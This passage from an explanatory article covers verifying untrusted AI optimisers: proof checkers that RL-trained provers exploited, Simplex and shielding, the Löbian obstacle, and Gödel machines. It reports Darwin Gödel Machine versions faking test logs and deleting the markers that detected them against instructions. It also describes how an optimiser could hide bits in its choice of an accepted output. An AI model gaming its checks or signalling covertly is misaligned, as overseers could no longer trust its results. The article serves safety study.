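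*LeanTree* suggests that reinforcement learning taught the smaller model to exploit the flaw. This is plausible, but nobody has published an experiment that isolates the cause. Rute notes that the forum had not seen the model's reasoning, where the bad step may have looked legitimate. In the invalid proof from a school-level benchmark, the unfinished step was a failed attempt to prove the inequality between arithmetic and geometric means, which is true.

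### Why reward leads to rare flaws

The model didn't need to know about the flaw to exploit it. At each training step, Ren and colleagues sampled 32 proofs for each of 256 problems, or 8,192 in total. A flaw that affects one proof in a million would turn up about once every 122 steps. The training algorithm compares each proof with the other 31 for the same problem. If those fail, only the flawed proof earns a reward, and training makes similar proofs more likely, so false acceptances that were rare at first become common.

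Many proving models are trained against a proof checker. In the forum discussion *A more robust RL pipeline?*, GasStationManager (2025) objects that such pipelines "incentivize the models to break the proof checker" and don't alert anyone when a model succeeds. One suggestion in the discussion is to add *canaries*, theorems known to be false, to the training problems. If the model "proves" one, the checker has a flaw. Rute replies that a language model may not try to prove a statement that looks false. GasStationManager also worries that if developers discard every model that proves a canary, they may be left with models that avoid canaries. An unproved canary, like a failed adversarial attack, therefore doesn't show that the checker is sound.

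Strict checkers can be too slow for training, which makes the problem worse. One strict Lean checker took about 20 seconds on a recent proof, and its developer guesses that training needs checks of about a second or less. Developers therefore have a reason to train with a quick checker and keep the strict one for final results. Those results are then as reliable as the strict checker, but the model may have learned to write proofs that only the quick checker accepts.

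### Turner's argument about graders

Alex Turner, an AI alignment researcher, makes a broader objection in *Don't design agents which exploit adversarial inputs* (2022). He criticises designs in which an actor searches for plans that a grader will score highly. The grader might be a trained model that predicts how good people would find each plan. Among the vast number of possible plans, some will score far above their real value. The actor has an incentive to choose those plans, and a more capable actor is more likely to find them. Improving the grader solves the problem only if no overrated plan remains that the actor can find. Turner thinks designers should instead build agents that care about the outcome itself and so have no motive to fool a grader.

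A propose-and-check pipeline resembles what he criticises, because its optimiser searches for whatever the verifier accepts. However, a proof checker can meet the demand that a learned grader cannot. A learned grader generalises from examples, and nothing guarantees that its scores are right for plans unlike those examples. A proof checker accepts a proof only if every step follows from fixed rules. If the rules are sound and the program applies them correctly, every accepted proof is valid, so the optimiser can gain acceptance only by finding a valid proof.

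This reply is convincing when the requirement can be written as a theorem, although the theorem may not express what people wanted. It does not help with plans that only human judgement can assess, and Turner's argument still fully applies to those. The reply also depends on the correctness of the code in the trusted base, because the program must apply the rules correctly.

### Ways to shrink the trusted base

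The main remedies differ in what they leave users to trust.

| Remedy | What users no longer have to trust | What they still have to trust |
|---|---|---|
| Small proof kernel | The proof search and most of the proof assistant | The kernel, the axioms, the theorem's statement and the code that passes proofs to the kernel |
| Independent second checker | Each checker on its own | That no candidate fools both, and any code they share |
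| Verifier that emits proofs | The verifier's search and calculations | The proof checker and its description of the problem |
| Formally verified checker | The checker's source code | The proof assistant and the formal model of the machine |
| Automated proof of a certifier's rules | Hand-written proofs about the rules | The solver, the formal language and the code that applies the rules |

#### Small kernels

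The DeepSeek case shows that a small kernel needs careful code around it. Rute (2025), in *FRO's new verifier*, asked Henrik Böving, who was developing an official checker for Lean, how it works. The user supplies a trusted file that states the theorem, and the checker assumes that the file with the proof may be hostile. It then takes the following steps:

1. It compiles the hostile file in a sandbox, which limits what any program inside the file can do.
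2. A separate process, also in a sandbox, exports the result as data.
3. The checker confirms that the proof uses only permitted axioms and that the theorem and its definitions match the trusted file.
4. The kernel checks the whole proof, including the library results it relies on.

The logic outside the kernel and the protective steps takes 176 lines. This design would have rejected the DeepSeek proofs, because a theorem missing from the exported data cannot pass.

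The list of permitted axioms also matters. Lean has a command that runs compiled code and accepts the result as proved, which adds the compiler to the trusted base. GasStationManager found the command in 11 published solutions by another proving model, Kimina-Prover. A language model examined one of these solutions, which used the command only to count a small set. This use seems harmless, but the kernel alone does not guarantee the result.

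A sound kernel does not protect a user who relies on what the screen displays. Trail of Bits' *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* (2026) shows Lean 4.33.1 marking an absurdly short proof as correct. The fault was in a low-level text-handling function and did not involve the kernel's soundness.

#### Second checkers

Kernels have flaws too, and in July 2026 Lean's developers released two fixes within a week. Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.32.1* (2026) credits Patrick Hulin with discovering the first flaw, with help from the AI model GPT-5.6 Sol. A hostile program could exploit that flaw only by running in the same process as the kernel, and the flaw did not affect comparator, the recommended checker.

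The second flaw was worse. Ramana Kumar published an AI-assisted "disproof" of the Collatz conjecture, an open problem about repeatedly halving a number if it is even, or tripling it and adding 1 if it is odd. According to Leonardo de Moura's *Postmortem for Lean kernel soundness bug #14576*, Kiran Gopinathan reduced the disproof to a short proof of a contradiction three days later, and the developers pushed a fix within an hour of his report. The Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.32.2* (2026) confirms that comparator was vulnerable this time.

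An independent checker, nanoda, lacked this flaw but had another, since fixed, and Kumar showed that a single proof could exploit both. Two unrelated flaws would almost never affect the same proof by chance, but an optimiser can search for a proof that combines them. A second checker therefore offers limited protection, though it still helps because the optimiser has to find a flaw in each checker while both flaws remain unfixed.

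Language models can also review proofs, but they are unreliable as a final check. In May 2025, GasStationManager gave one of the invalid DeepSeek proofs to OpenAI's o3 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 without access to Lean. Both models rejected it, but they also rejected a proof that Lean's checkers had accepted.

#### Proofs from verifiers and about verifiers

A neural network verifier can attach a proof to each claim for a simpler program to check. If that program reads the network independently, a mistake like the one in auto_LiRPA causes it to reject the proof instead of accepting a false claim. Zhou and colleagues note that such verifiers exist, but that this proof-checking method is tied to one base verifier and cannot test most of the others.

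The program that checks these proofs can itself be formally proved correct, as CryptOpt's checker has been. For neural networks, the correctness proof would have to cover the arithmetic that the deployed system uses. A checker proved correct for real-number arithmetic would have no ordinary coding mistakes, but it could still accept the networks that Szász and colleagues built.

Singh and colleagues automate a different part of the work. Their tool, ProveSound, takes the mathematical rules of a network certifier, written in a special-purpose language, and tries to prove them sound for networks of any architecture. Checking each possible network is impossible, so ProveSound uses symbols for the neurons that a rule involves and assumes only that their existing bounds hold. It then asks a solver whether any values could break the new bounds. For DeepPoly's upper line, for example, the question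 is whether there are numbers *l* < 0 < *u* and *x* between *l* and *u* such that

$$\mathrm{relu}(x) > \frac{u(x-l)}{u-l}.$$

If the solver proves that there are none, the line is valid for every neuron whose range includes both signs, in a network of any depth.

ProveSound checks the rules but not the libraries that implement them. Singh and colleagues explain that these libraries, including auto_LiRPA, are large and use features that are hard to verify, such as direct manipulation of memory addresses. A proof that the average pooling rule is sound would therefore not have revealed that auto_LiRPA was moving the window by the wrong distance.

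## Decisions in sequence and agents that approve their successors

The soundness theorem covers each returned answer separately, but some requirements concern several answers together. Suppose a company has spent 60 of a budget of 100, and two AI agents each ask to spend 30. A verifier that checks each request against the 60 already spent accepts both, because either one alone would bring spending to 90, which is within the budget. Together they bring it to 120.

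Database researchers call this kind of failure *write skew*. *Provably Auditable and Safe LLM Agents from Human-Authored Ontologies* (Sterling, 2026) gives a similar example, in which one agent may spend $45,000 and another $60,000 from a $100,000 budget. Each agent sees only its own part of the system's data, so both can pay at once and exceed the budget.

The remedy is to check requests one at a time and update the balance before the next check. The first request for 30 then raises spending to 90, and the verifier rejects the second. In Sterling's design, agents can only propose changes, and a single component that sees the whole system accepts a change only if every listed *invariant* still holds afterwards. An invariant is a statement that must always be true of the system, such as "total spending is at most 100". If it is true at the start and every accepted change preserves it, it stays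 true.

Sterling proves this for arbitrary proposals, including those from a language model that an attacker has manipulated. The proof does not help if the invariant is wrong. One version of the design also lets a human supervisor approve changes that break an invariant.

The company could instead give each agent its own allowance of 20. The agents could then act without coordination, and total spending would stay within the limit. But the check would be incomplete, because the verifier would reject both requests for 30 even though the budget could cover one of them.

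Sometimes the verifier has to store more than a total. Suppose it lets a company publish the average salary of a team of ten, which is £50,000. One person leaves, and the company publishes the new average, £49,000. Anyone can now subtract 9 × £49,000 from 10 × £50,000 and learn that the person who left earned £59,000. Neither average reveals a salary on its own, so a verifier that has no record of the first will accept the second.

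### A safe step into an unavoidable crash

A single sequence of decisions can also fail even though every step passes its check. A car travelling at 20 m/s that brakes at 5 m/s² needs 20²/(2 × 5) = 40 metres to stop. Suppose it is 45 metres from a wall, and a filter checks only whether the next second is free of collisions. The optimiser proposes holding the speed, and the filter accepts because the car will cover only 20 of the 45 metres. The car is then 25 metres from the wall, and even with full braking it will hit the wall at about 12 m/s.

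Checking two or three seconds ahead only moves the problem to higher speeds. The repair is to require that the fallback stays safe from every state the system reaches. Call a state *recoverable* if the fallback, used from then on, never violates the specification. With full braking as the fallback, the car's state is recoverable when

$$\text{gap} \;\ge\; \frac{v^2}{2 \times 5},$$

where *v* is its speed. The filter now accepts an action only if nothing goes wrong while it lasts and every state it could lead to is recoverable. If the car starts in a recoverable state, it stays in one. An accepted action ends in a recoverable state by the filter's rule, and the fallback does so by definition.

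At 45 metres, this filter rejects the proposal to hold the speed, because the remaining 25 metres would be less than 40. The car brakes and stops 5 metres from the wall. With a gap of 60 metres or more, the filter would have accepted the proposal.

For single answers, the default action had to satisfy the specification on every input. No default can do that for a car, because a car heading for a wall 10 metres away at 20 m/s will crash whatever action it takes. With the recoverability condition, the fallback has to work only in the states the filter allows the car to reach.

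A better fallback therefore gives the optimiser more freedom. A car that can brake at 8 m/s² stops from 20 m/s in 25 metres, so its filter can safely accept another second at that speed from 45 metres away.

#### Simplex and shielding

Engineers use this idea in the *Simplex architecture*, which Lui Sha and colleagues developed in the 1990s to let people upgrade control software while it was running. It has a complex controller that performs well, a simple controller that engineers can prove safe, and a switch. The complex controller normally runs the system. When its next command could take the system outside the recoverable states, the switch transfers control to the simple controller. The trusted base contains the simple controller, the switch and the model of the physical system, but not the complex controller, which could be a neural network.

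*Shielding*, which Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues introduced for reinforcement learning, doesn't need a fallback written in advance. A program uses a model of the system to compute which states still offer a way to stay safe. It starts with all states that do not already violate the specification, then repeatedly removes any state in which every action could lead outside the remaining set, until no more states need removing.

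Suppose a drone must never be away from its charger with an empty battery. Each step uses one unit of charge, whether the drone moves one cell or hovers. Let *d* be its distance from the charger and *b* its charge.

1. States with *d* ≥ 1 and *b* = 0 violate the specification.
2. States with *d* ≥ 2 and *b* = 1 go next, because any move leaves the drone away from the charger with no charge.
3. States with *d* ≥ 3 and *b* = 2 follow, because any move leads to a state already removed.

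When the process ends, the remaining states are those with *d* ≤ *b*. The shield lets the drone fly one cell further out only if it will still have enough charge to return. A shield can either give the learner a list of permitted actions at each step or let the learner choose and replace any unsafe choice.

The computation finds the largest set of safe states, whereas a Simplex switch is limited by what one particular fallback can do. But it must consider every state in the model. Ten variables with 100 values each give 10²⁰ states, so the method is practical only for small or heavily simplified models.

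### The suggester-verifier agent

In both designs, people prove the checker safe and then leave it in place. An AI agent that can rewrite its own code could replace its checker, so it needs a way to judge what a new checker would accept. Fallenstein and Soares study this problem using the agent mentioned earlier, in which an untrusted component suggests actions.

Their agent makes an observation *o* and chooses an action *a*. EU(*o*, *a*) is the expected utility of that action, a number from 0 to 1 that measures how good its consequences are on average. The agent has a *fallback policy* π, which gives a default action π(*o*) for every observation. It proceeds as follows:

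1. The *suggester*, which is the untrusted optimiser, looks at *o*. It returns either an error or an action *a* with a formal proof.
2. The proof has to establish the *target theorem*, EU(*o*, *a*) ≥ EU(*o*, π(*o*)), in a fixed formal theory *T*. *T* could be ZFC, the standard axioms of set theory.
3. The agent checks the proof. If it is valid, the agent takes action *a*, and otherwise it takes the default action π(*o*).

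The agent needs only a definition of EU that proofs can refer to. It never has to calculate either expected utility, because a proof can show that one quantity is at least as large as another even if nobody can compute them.

If everything *T* proves is true, the agent's expected utility is always at least as high as that of its fallback policy. The default action meets this specification automatically, since it is as good as itself. The guarantee is only relative to the default, so if the default is terrible, the agent may take any action that is provably no worse.

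### Approving a successor

In this model, an action determines both what the agent does in the world and what code it will run next. Leaving the code unchanged counts as installing an identical successor. An agent that cannot justify any successor of its own design therefore cannot justify keeping its current code.

Suppose the agent considers installing a successor of the same design with a new fallback policy. The successor will observe either A or B, each with probability ½. The old fallback action is worth 0.5. The new fallback policy would earn 0.4 after A and 0.7 after B, an average of 0.55. Since the successor will deviate from the new policy only if it has a proof that the deviation is at least as good, it should average at least 0.55. Installing it therefore looks better than taking the old fallback action, even though nobody has predicted what the successor will do.

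To turn this into a proof of the target theorem, the agent has to establish three things in *T*:

- The new fallback policy would do at least as well as the old fallback action. This is a fact about the environment, and Fallenstein and Soares assume that *T* can prove it.
- The successor will either take its fallback action or have a proof that its chosen action is at least as good. The agent can show this by examining the successor's code.
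- If the successor has such a proof, the statement it proves is true.

The designers of the first agent relied on the last point because they believed that *T* proves only true statements. The agent has to prove that point within *T*, but a theorem of logic prevents it from doing so.

### Löb's theorem

Write □φ for "*T* proves φ". If the successor also uses *T*, the agent needs *T* to prove □φ → φ for statements φ about the successor's actions. Löb's theorem (1955) states that a theory containing ordinary arithmetic can prove □φ → φ only if it already proves φ. The theorem follows from Gödel's second incompleteness theorem, which says that no consistent theory of this kind proves its own consistency:

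1. Suppose *T* proves □φ → φ. Add "φ is false" to *T* as a new axiom.
2. The enlarged theory then proves that *T* does not prove φ, because otherwise φ would be true.
3. If *T* does not prove φ, then adding "φ is false" to *T* causes no contradiction. The enlarged theory can carry out this argument too, so it proves its own consistency.
4. By Gödel's theorem, the enlarged theory must be inconsistent. So "φ is false" contradicts *T*, which means that *T* proves φ.

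The case where φ is "0 = 1" shows how serious this is: any *T* that proves "if *T* proves 0 = 1, then 0 = 1" also proves 0 = 1. In the agent's case, *T* would have to prove that every action the successor could take is at least as good as its fallback action, so the new fallback policy would be the worst policy possible.

Designers can add an axiom stating that whatever *T* proves is true, but this makes *T* inconsistent. An inconsistent theory proves every target theorem, so verification is no longer sound, and the agent could check each proof correctly and still accept a disastrous action. If the designers leave the axiom out and use ZFC, the argument for the successor no longer works. Verification is then much less complete, because the agent rejects even obviously safe changes to its code.

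Researchers call this the *Löbian obstacle*. Yudkowsky and Herreshoff study it in *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI (OPFAI #2)*. They call an agent *tiling* if it will approve building agents very similar to itself, which can do the same in turn, like a repeating pattern of tiles.

### The procrastination paradox

Fallenstein and Soares also give an example that shows, without any formal logic, why an agent should not trust its successors too readily. An agent wants someone to press a button and does not care when. It can press the button now, or wait and face the same choice at the next step. It reasons that at the next step it will either press the button or have found a proof that the button will be pressed anyway. The button gets pressed in both cases, so the agent concludes that it can wait. It concludes the same at every later step, so it never presses the button.

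In the formal version, pressing the button is the fallback action and has utility 1, while waiting has the utility of whatever the agent does next. With the axiom that *T* proves only true statements, the agent can prove that waiting is at least as good as pressing. The Löbian obstacle prevents a bad decision here, because an agent that uses ZFC can't complete that proof and so takes the fallback action.

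Like the two requests for 30, the delays are harmless individually but not together. Checking for recoverability doesn't help, because the agent can always press the button later. A step-by-step check works when the requirement is that something bad never happens, since any violation occurs at a definite time. But no single step violates a requirement that something good eventually happens. Sterling's theorems also cover only the first kind of requirement. A deadline avoids the problem, because an agent that has to press the button by step 10 cannot justify waiting at step 10.

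Replacing proofs with probabilities doesn't remove the paradox. *Reflective oracles and the procrastination paradox* considers agents that consult an imaginary device that predicts what programs will do, including programs that consult the device. The device's answers only have to be consistent with each other, so it can assign probability 1 to the button eventually being pressed even though every agent waits. Fallenstein and Soares report that an earlier system based on probabilistic logic had almost the same flaw.

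### Ways around the obstacle

#### Weaker theories for later agents

Löb's theorem applies when the agent and its successor use the same theory, so one option is to give the successor a weaker theory. Let *T*₀ be ZFC, and let each theory *T*ₙ₊₁ be *T*ₙ plus axioms stating that everything *T*ₙ proves is true. An agent that uses *T*₇ can then approve a successor that uses *T*₆, which can approve one that uses *T*₅, and so on.

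After seven changes, the agent is using ZFC and can approve no more successors in this way. Starting from *T*₁,₀₀₀ only delays this point and requires the designers to believe more axioms at the start. Because even running unchanged code counts as a succession, the limit also restricts how long the agent can justify continuing to run.

#### An endless sequence for a narrower class of claims

Fallenstein found an infinite sequence of theories that prove only true statements, in which each theory *T*ₙ proves that the next one, *T*ₙ₊₁, is reliable. The index now goes up at each step, so an agent can approve successors without limit. The sequence avoids the usual obstacle because the reliability proof covers only claims of the form

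$$\text{for every } \ell,\; \psi(k,\ell),$$

where a computer can decide whether ψ(*k*, ℓ) is true for any particular *k* and ℓ. An example is "for every time ℓ, the AI has not destroyed the world by time ℓ". If such a claim is false, it fails at a definite time. The claim that someone will eventually press the button does not have this form. The restriction is essential, because no infinite sequence of true theories can have each one prove the next reliable for every statement.

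To use this sequence for expected utility, Fallenstein and Soares replace the single utility with a sum over time that gives later steps less weight. If the weights are 1, ½, ¼ and so on, everything after the tenth step adds at most 1/512. If the new action is worse than the fallback action, a long enough finite calculation will therefore show it, so the target theorem has the required form.

The drawback is that the agent can no longer have certain goals. Pressing the button now is worth 1 and pressing it at the next step is worth ½, so the agent has no reason to wait, but it also can't be indifferent to when the button is pressed. The environment must also be simple enough for a computer to calculate expected utilities exactly. Fallenstein and Soares call these results partial solutions and leave the problem open.

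*Vingean Reflection: Open Problems* is more positive. It points out that two other constructions, *parametric polymorphism* and the *consistency waterfall*, already avoid both the obstacle and the paradox, and that researchers have not explained clearly enough what is still missing. It discusses one complaint, that an agent should be able to trust its own reasoning as it trusts other reliable parts of the world.

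#### Agents that maximise expected utility

*Understanding Trust* (Demski, Hsia and Rapoport, 2025) drops the requirement of proof. It builds on Stuart Armstrong's observation that Löb's theorem does not hold for probabilistic reasoning. The paper defines an agent as trusting a later version of itself if the agent would not prefer to modify that version when given the chance.

Demski and colleagues' simplest result concerns an agent that chooses its entire policy at once, covering every observation it might make. They assume that the environment rewards only outward behaviour, not how the agent is built. For every policy that involves self-modification, another policy produces the same behaviour without it and earns the same reward, so the agent never strictly prefers to modify itself. But they acknowledge that this involves hardly any trust, because the agent leaves nothing for a later version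 to decide.

An agent that chooses one action at a time can have a good reason to modify itself. Suppose it must press a red or a green button twice, and its memory of the first press is erased before the second. It gets $10 for pressing green both times, $5 for red both times, and nothing otherwise. If it believes there is a 90% chance that its other choice is red, then red is worth $4.50 on average and green $1. It chooses red, although committing to green both times would earn it $10.

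Demski and colleagues first rule out such cases with an assumption they call "bold and unjustifiable", and then look for a more realistic one. They present all their theorems as sketches. Even a complete theorem of this kind would show only that an agent has no incentive to change its design, which is bad if the design is unsafe.

#### Keeping the verifier out of reach

The obstacle arises because the agent must vouch for its successor's reasoning. A propose-and-check pipeline with a fixed external verifier does not require this. If the optimiser rewrites itself, the same verifier checks the new version's outputs, and the soundness theorem still holds. A Simplex switch works the same way when engineers install a new complex controller.

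A fixed verifier can't improve, so it may reject more and more good proposals as the optimiser's methods become harder for it to follow. Someone then has to approve a new verifier, and if the AI system makes that decision, the same problem arises again.

### The Gödel machine

*Gödel Machines* (Schmidhuber, 2003) describes a self-improving program that can change everything except its hardware. The program starts with one part that acts in the world and another that searches for proofs. Its axioms describe the hardware, the program's own code, the environment and the utility function. When the program finds a proof that a particular rewrite is useful, it makes the change, which may also replace the proof searcher.

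The target theorem here is stronger than the suggester-verifier agent's. It states that

$$\text{utility of switching now} \;>\; \text{utility of continuing to search}.$$

The option to keep searching includes every better rewrite that the program might find later. Schmidhuber concludes that any rewrite the machine carries out is globally optimal, meaning that starting it now is better than waiting for an alternative. He assumes only that the axioms are consistent, which is not quite enough, because consistent axioms can still be wrong about the hardware or the environment. The machine could then prove from them that a harmful rewrite is useful.

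The proof searcher tries programs that generate proofs, and gives each a share of the time according to a probability assigned in advance. If some program would find the proof quickly, the searcher takes at most a constant factor longer, about one divided by that program's probability. For a program 100 binary instructions long, the factor can be 2¹⁰⁰. Schmidhuber hopes the machine will find a provably better searcher early and switch to it.

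A Gödel machine ignores any improvement whose usefulness it can't prove. Schmidhuber doesn't consider this a serious loss, because he argues that people can't do much either when no proof exists. Fallenstein and Soares give reasons to doubt this, since a Gödel machine that uses the same theory as its successor faces the Löbian obstacle and may reject a rewrite that its designers can see is safe.

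They also identify a difficulty with the fallback, which is to keep running the same machine. The machine can't prove that its own theory is consistent, and an inconsistent theory could later lead it to accept any rewrite, including, by luck, the best one possible. Because the machine can't rule this out, it is hard for it to prove that any rewrite is strictly better than carrying on.

Some proofs avoid this problem. In one of Schmidhuber's examples, the machine earns a reward each time it presses a lever, but its initial program has a long set-up phase that earns nothing. Pressing the lever immediately is better than anything the set-up phase could lead to, so the machine doesn't need to predict what its searcher would find. Rewrites that are good only because the new version will reason better are much harder to justify.

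### Benchmarks in place of proofs

Sakana AI's *The Darwin Gödel Machine* calls the need for proof impractical and replaces it with testing. The system is a coding agent that edits its own Python code. Sakana AI built it with Jeff Clune's laboratory at the University of British Columbia. Each new version attempts a set of programming tasks and joins an archive with its score, and the search can continue from any archived version.

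The agent's score rose from 20.0% to 50.0% on SWE-bench, a set of real software problems, and from 14.2% to 30.7% on Polyglot, which covers several programming languages. Some of the best agent's ancestors scored lower than their own parents. A Gödel machine could not have accepted those changes, because it has to prove that each change is an improvement. Giving up proof made the search feasible and allowed it to keep changes that lowered the score at first.

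Replacing the proof with a benchmark score gives up soundness. A valid target theorem covers everything the new version might do, provided the axioms are true, whereas a benchmark score covers only the tasks that the version attempted. The score can also be manipulated. Sakana AI reports that some versions wrote fake logs of running and passing tests on their code. The researchers then asked the system to reduce this behaviour and scored it on doing so. Some versions removed the markers that the scoring function used to detect fake logs, despite an instruction not to, and one achieved a perfect score that way.

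The researchers caught this because they keep a record of every change. The optimiser was able to alter something the verifier depended on, which violates a basic condition of the soundness theorem. Moving the markers out of the agent's reach would have stopped this particular trick, but a good benchmark result would still not have been a proof.

### Evaluators that change at checkpoints

A fixed benchmark also limits progress. Alex Iacob, quoted in the University of Cambridge's *The Red Queen hypothesis*, says that a self-improving agent "can only get as good as the test that scores it". *The Red Queen Gödel Machine* (Iacob, Jovanović and colleagues, 2026) therefore lets the evaluators improve along with the agents. The evaluators are also AI agents, such as code reviewers and proof graders.

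Scores would be meaningless if the evaluator could change at any moment, so the search runs in *epochs*. During an epoch, one frozen evaluator judges all the agents while candidate replacements compete on an *anchor*, a fixed set of examples with trusted answers. If the best candidate beats the current evaluator on the anchor, it takes over at the end of the epoch, and the system deletes every score that depended on the old evaluator. Cambridge Machine Learning Systems Lab's *Who evaluates the evaluator* (2026) compares this to a teacher who raises the difficulty only after the student has mastered the current level.

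The comparison on the anchor uses a cautious estimate of each evaluator's success rate, the 5th percentile of a probability distribution over the true rate. An evaluator that was right on 8 of 10 examples gets about 0.53, and one that was right on 70 of 100 gets about 0.62. The second ranks higher because the first one's success on only 10 examples could be luck.

#### What the checkpoints guarantee

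Iacob and colleagues prove a limit on how much worse a new evaluator can be. Let *Q*(*e*) be the true score of evaluator *e* on the anchor, and suppose every estimate is within η of the true score. Then

$$Q(e_{\text{new}}) \;\ge\; Q(e_{\text{old}}) - 2\eta.$$

If η is two percentage points, a replacement can lower the true score by at most four points. Ten replacements could lower it by up to 40 points if each used fresh estimates and every error favoured the candidate. Testing every candidate on the whole anchor removes the estimation error, so each replacement raises the score.

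This guarantee covers only the anchor. An evaluator can do well on the trusted examples and still have a flaw that the agents learn to exploit. The search also reuses the same validation data at every checkpoint, so evaluators can become fitted to it. Iacob and colleagues measure the final results on a separate test set, but that doesn't protect decisions made during the search.

Unlike the Darwin Gödel Machine, the Red Queen design does not keep a single standard for the whole search. Its theoretical guarantees, which come from an earlier search method with a fixed score, apply only within an epoch. Where no benchmark exists, as in writing papers, an agent that wins in one epoch may lose under the next evaluator, so the system cannot identify an overall winner.

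#### How well it works

The best coding agent from this search solved 82.1% of the held-out tasks on DeepSWE, a software engineering benchmark, compared with 75.0% for a search with a fixed evaluator. Tests can check code directly, so this is good evidence that a changing evaluator can guide a search well. The evidence is weaker where the final judges are also AI models. A panel of four AI reviewers accepted an average of 40.5% of the best writing agent's papers, compared with 21.8% for the fixed search. But the individual reviewers accepted 5%, 40%, 86% and 31% of that agent's papers, so they did not share a standard.

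In proof writing, the best agent had a higher average grade than an existing human-designed system (4.33 out of 7 against 4.07) but earned full marks less often (48.3% of cases against 55.0%). The margins of error are too large to say which system is better, but the direction of these differences matters because a nearly correct proof raises the average grade even though a sound proof checker would reject it.

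The checkpoints can correct flaws that someone has noticed. One reviewer from the fixed search accepted AI-written papers at 1.42 to 1.91 times the rate for human-written ones. Iacob and colleagues rewarded new reviewers for rejecting AI-written papers that an earlier reviewer had accepted. The search then found a reviewer that accepted both kinds at similar rates and still agreed with the trusted decisions 80% of the time. The University of Cambridge describes the research as preliminary and says longer searches are needed to see how far it can go.

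## Which of the acceptable outputs the optimiser returns

A sound verifier stops bad outputs from leaving the pipeline, but the optimiser still chooses among the good ones. Suppose the graph in the earlier two-colouring problem consists of 20 separate edges. Each edge can be coloured in two ways, so there are 2²⁰ = 1,048,576 correct answers. An optimiser could use these 20 choices to encode a four-letter word, at five bits per letter, and the verifier would accept the colouring because it is correct.

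A choice among *N* acceptable outputs can carry up to log₂ *N* bits of information. If the pipeline releases the certificate along with the answer, the choice of certificate can carry more.

The choice can also serve the optimiser's own aim when nobody is reading a hidden message in the output. Suppose a purchasing optimiser has to pick a supplier that meets a price limit and a quality standard, and eight suppliers do. If one of the eight wrote the optimiser, the optimiser can pick that supplier every time. Choosing one supplier from eight takes only three bits, and every purchase meets the specification.

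### Random constraints

In *How to safely use an optimizer*, a post on the forum LessWrong, Fischer (2024) proposes a way to remove most of this freedom. He imagines an "Oracle", a powerful optimiser that finds outputs with low values of an objective *f* but may also be pursuing a different objective *f*′. The user accepts any output *x* for which *f*(*x*) is below a threshold. *S* is the set of acceptable outputs, and *D* is the subset of dangerous ones, which were really optimised for *f*′. Fischer assumes that *D* is much smaller than *S*.

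The user then picks a random set *R* and requires the output to belong to *R* as well. If *R* has the right size, it will probably contain some acceptable outputs but no dangerous ones. In that case, even an all-powerful Oracle cannot return a dangerous output that passes, because none exists.

Fischer specifies *R* with a random hash function, which assigns every possible output a number from 0 to *m* − 1. *R* contains the outputs numbered 0. For outputs written as strings of bits, 15 parity checks make a suitable hash function with *m* = 2¹⁵. For each check, the user picks a random subset of the bit positions and flips a coin to decide whether the number of 1s in those positions must be odd or even. Any given output passes one check with probability ½ and all 15 with probability 2⁻¹⁵. The verifier can run the checks almost instantly.

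Fischer proves two bounds:

$$\Pr[\text{a dangerous output survives}] \le \frac{|D|}{m}, \qquad \Pr[\text{no acceptable output survives}] < \frac{m}{|S|}.$$

The first bound adds the probability 1/*m* for each dangerous output. The second requires the hash values of any two outputs to be independent, as they are with the parity checks. The number of survivors then has mean |*S*|/*m* and a variance smaller than that mean. By Chebyshev's inequality, the chance of no survivors is at most the variance divided by the square of the mean, which is less than *m*/|*S*|.

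Suppose there are 2²⁰ acceptable outputs, of which at most 2⁵ = 32 are dangerous, and *m* is 2¹⁵. On average, 32 acceptable outputs survive. The chance that any dangerous output survives is at most 2⁵/2¹⁵ = 2⁻¹⁰, or about 0.1%, and the chance that no acceptable output survives is below 2¹⁵/2²⁰ = 1/32, or about 3%. The second bound is conservative. If every output survived independently of all the others, the chance of no survivors would be about *e*⁻³², less than one in 70 trillion.

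The optimiser now has about 5 bits of choice, down from 20. Raising *m* to 2²⁰ would leave about one acceptable output and reduce the first bound to one in 32,768, but if outputs survived fully independently, there would be a 37% chance that no acceptable output remained. The two bounds always multiply to |*D*|/|*S*|, so changing *m* lowers one only by raising the other, and both can be small only if dangerous outputs are rare.

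### Are dangerous outputs rare?

Fischer argues that a plan to take over the world is extremely hard to devise, so very few outputs can contain one. He limits this claim to modest goals, because if the user asks an AI that runs a paperclip factory for 10³⁰ paperclips, most outputs that achieve the goal will be disastrous. One commenter doubts that the claim holds for any "pivotal act", an action drastic enough to prevent an AI catastrophe, because most such acts involve technology that could itself take over the world. The commenter still thinks the method looks very useful for anything less ambitious.

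The number of outputs matters here, rather than the number of plans, and the two can differ greatly. Suppose the outputs are programs of exactly 1,000 bits, and a program can fill unused space with an arbitrary comment. A dangerous program that needs 900 bits has 2¹⁰⁰ versions, while a safe one that needs 990 has only 2¹⁰. The versions of a single dangerous program could therefore outnumber the safe outputs. A rule that forbids comments and fixes the layout of the code would remove much of this padding.

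In a comment on Fischer's post, the writer Gwern objects that dangerous outputs are common because plans can be dangerous because of what they leave out. His example is a plan to cure cancer that rents cloud computers and sets up databases, but never changes the databases' default password. Within hours, strangers copy the Oracle and remove its safety training. The Oracle doesn't have to devise anything, since most plans of this kind contain some security hole. If it had only one choice, it could pick a database that ships with a default password over one that doesn't, and give respectable technical reasons.

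Fischer replies that this is a different and easier threat, because people would be defending themselves against accidents and human hackers, and could keep the Oracle on a computer with no internet connection. A commenter adds, and Fischer agrees, that having two surviving outputs does not let the Oracle choose the database. It can only choose between two complete plans, and both may use the same database.

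Gwern and Fischer are each partly right. If half of the 2²⁰ acceptable plans have a security hole, then 32 survivors will almost certainly include at least one that does, and a hostile optimiser will return it. Even if only one plan in 32 is dangerous, there is about a 63% chance that at least one dangerous plan survives. With *m* = 2²⁰ that chance falls to about 3%, but the pipeline will often return nothing. Against a hostile optimiser, the chance that a returned answer is dangerous can approach the share of dangerous outputs in *S*, but cannot go below it. Fischer's method therefore removes malicious selection but leaves the danger that a random acceptable output would carry. Gwern's plans need a better specification because even a randomly chosen one is likely to be dangerous.

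### Are the constraints independent of the danger?

The user must draw the random bits without any influence from the optimiser. An optimiser that supplied the bits could look for a hash function that one of its dangerous outputs satisfies.

The danger must also be a property of the output itself. Suppose a second AI system reads the answer, and the two systems have agreed on what each choice means. If the second system can work out which 32 outputs survived, it learns five bits from the position of the returned output in that list. None of the 32 is dangerous on its own, so *D* is empty, but the choice among them can still trigger something harmful.

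### When the optimiser returns nothing

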